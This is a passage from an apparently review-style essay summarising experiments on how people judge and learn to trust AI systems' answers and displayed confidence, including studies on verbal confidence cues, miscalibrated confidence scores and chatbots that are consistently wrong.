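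This looks like the all-or-nothing behaviour of operators with clearly poor alarms, but some of those zeros may reflect agreement with the AI system. A very wide range is likely to include the participant's first estimate, and someone who sees their own figure inside the range has little reason to change it.

Behaviour also did not change most at the extremes. For estimates outside the range, successive increases in uncertainty due to chance lowered the weight by 13, 8 and 5 percentage points. Increases in uncertainty due to gaps in knowledge lowered it by 3, 15 and 7 points. People reacted most strongly overall to the clearest cases, but they also adjusted through the middle of the scale.

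### What users infer from wording

Chatbots usually give an answer in words, without a confidence score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how well people can judge whether such answers are right. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from one of three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o) and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but did not show it to participants.

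With the ordinary explanations, participants rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models contained useful information about their own errors that their wording did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

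The researchers then varied the wording. Participants gave higher estimates when an answer began with "I am sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and lower ones when it began with "I am not sure". They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People evidently respond to verbal confidence, but also to irrelevant features of the text.

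Steyvers and colleagues simulated better wording by keeping only the responses in which the expressed confidence matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the true accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

One reason is that an operator who correctly rejects an alarm knows there is no threat, while someone who rejects a model's answer of A still has to choose between B, C and D. If A is 40% likely to be right, the other three share the remaining 60%, so A may well be the best guess. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

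These language models are now old, and the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so their advice is more useful, but people have fewer chances to learn to recognize a wrong answer.

### Correcting for badly calibrated confidence

The confidence an AI system displays can be wrong. An overconfident system might show 90% for answers that are right only 70% of the time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 trials, their 200 online participants watched moving dots, saw which colour an AI system judged more common and how confident it was, and decided whether it was right. They received feedback after every trial.

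The two colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The system was right half the time for everyone, but the scores differed between four groups:

| Type of confidence | Best rule | Correct decisions, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
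| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence, but found it much harder to learn that high confidence meant a wrong answer. In the group where confidence was reversed, 44% of participants were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

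Li and Steyvers described this learning with a model in which people convert displayed confidence into a belief about accuracy:

log-odds of believed accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of displayed confidence

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero at 50%. The value *b* is the person's baseline trust in the system, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, the estimated averages were 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*. With these values, displayed confidences of 10%, 50% and 90% correspond to believed accuracies of 29%, 65% and 89%. People therefore initially trusted the least confident answers much more than the display justified.

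After each trial, both values change in proportion to the difference between the outcome and what the person expected, as in the delta rule. The change in *w* is also multiplied by the log-odds of the displayed confidence, so an equally surprising outcome changes *w* more than five times as much at 90% confidence as at 60%, and not at all at 50%.

If people learn this way, they learn the most about what confidence means from clear cases, which would support one version of Schuler's claim. But Li and Steyvers built this assumption into their model and did not test it separately. The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' decisions, and a different rule might do as well. The task also made learning unusually easy, because the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly and participants had no other evidence.

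### When users never learn the answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the chatbot argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They then measured whether it could persuade participants in the fifth, where it argued for either a right or a wrong answer.

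The first experiment kept 123 students and showed them the correct answer after each conversation. The second left out this feedback. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues report the following rates of persuasion:

| | Chatbot always right | Chatbot always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, a few conversations produced a difference of 46 percentage points. Without it, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference, and people followed the assistant about half the time even when it had always been wrong. The questions were hard (another group of students had answered only 47% correctly), so participants could seldom recognise bad advice themselves. Jones and colleagues note that in some earlier studies people adapted to human advisers without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their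 own.

Participants who received feedback generally followed the chatbot at first, and followed it less only when they saw that it was wrong. A clearly bad chatbot therefore changed their behaviour much more than a clearly good one. Schuler's drone operators started more cautiously, and their compliance rose even with mediocre alarms. How much people adjust seems to depend on how far an aid differs from their expectations, as well as on how clearly good or bad it is.

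Chatbots that are always right or always wrong are also extreme cases. After four conversations, users of a 70% accurate chatbot would have seen, on average, less than one error more than users of a 90% accurate one, which is too small a difference to tell the two chatbots apart.

Displayed information should matter more when feedback is missing, and this inference extends to chatbots, but the evidence for it is mixed. Yin and colleagues' results fit, since stated accuracy mattered much less once participants had seen the model's score, but Rechkemmer and Yin's results fit only partly. Before feedback, among participants whose model scored 55%, stated accuracy had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on self-reported trust and 0.17 on switching. After feedback, the effects across all participants were 0.10 and 0.19, so the effect shrank for trust but not for switching.

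Jones and colleagues varied feedback but did not tell participants how accurate the chatbot was. Researchers could test the inference directly by repeating the design, giving half the participants an accuracy figure, and checking whether it influences those who receive no feedback more than those who do.

### Does doubtful advice lead to checking?

Operators who can inspect the evidence often do so when an alarm is ambiguous. These experiments on AI advice cannot show whether users do the same, because they gave participants no independent way to check the advice. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded one who did. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the short-answer questions, and Yin and colleagues' participants had only the information on the screen. In this respect, the participants were like Manzey and colleagues' first group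 of students, who could not inspect the containers.

Users outside the laboratory can consult another source, but often do not. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that advice from generative AI made people more confident in themselves and in the AI, but they did not verify it enough. Displaying uncertainty may help. Holstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people depended less on a language model, and performed better, when it expressed uncertainty. They also cite one by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not their performance.

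Checking could matter more with chatbots than with alarms, because a user who doubts a chatbot's answer often has no good alternative answer without looking it up. The expected-value thresholds suggest that users should check answers of middling confidence if checking takes little enough time and effort. An experiment to test whether they do would have to provide a reliable source alongside the chatbot, vary the chatbot's accuracy and displayed confidence separately, and record when people consult the source.
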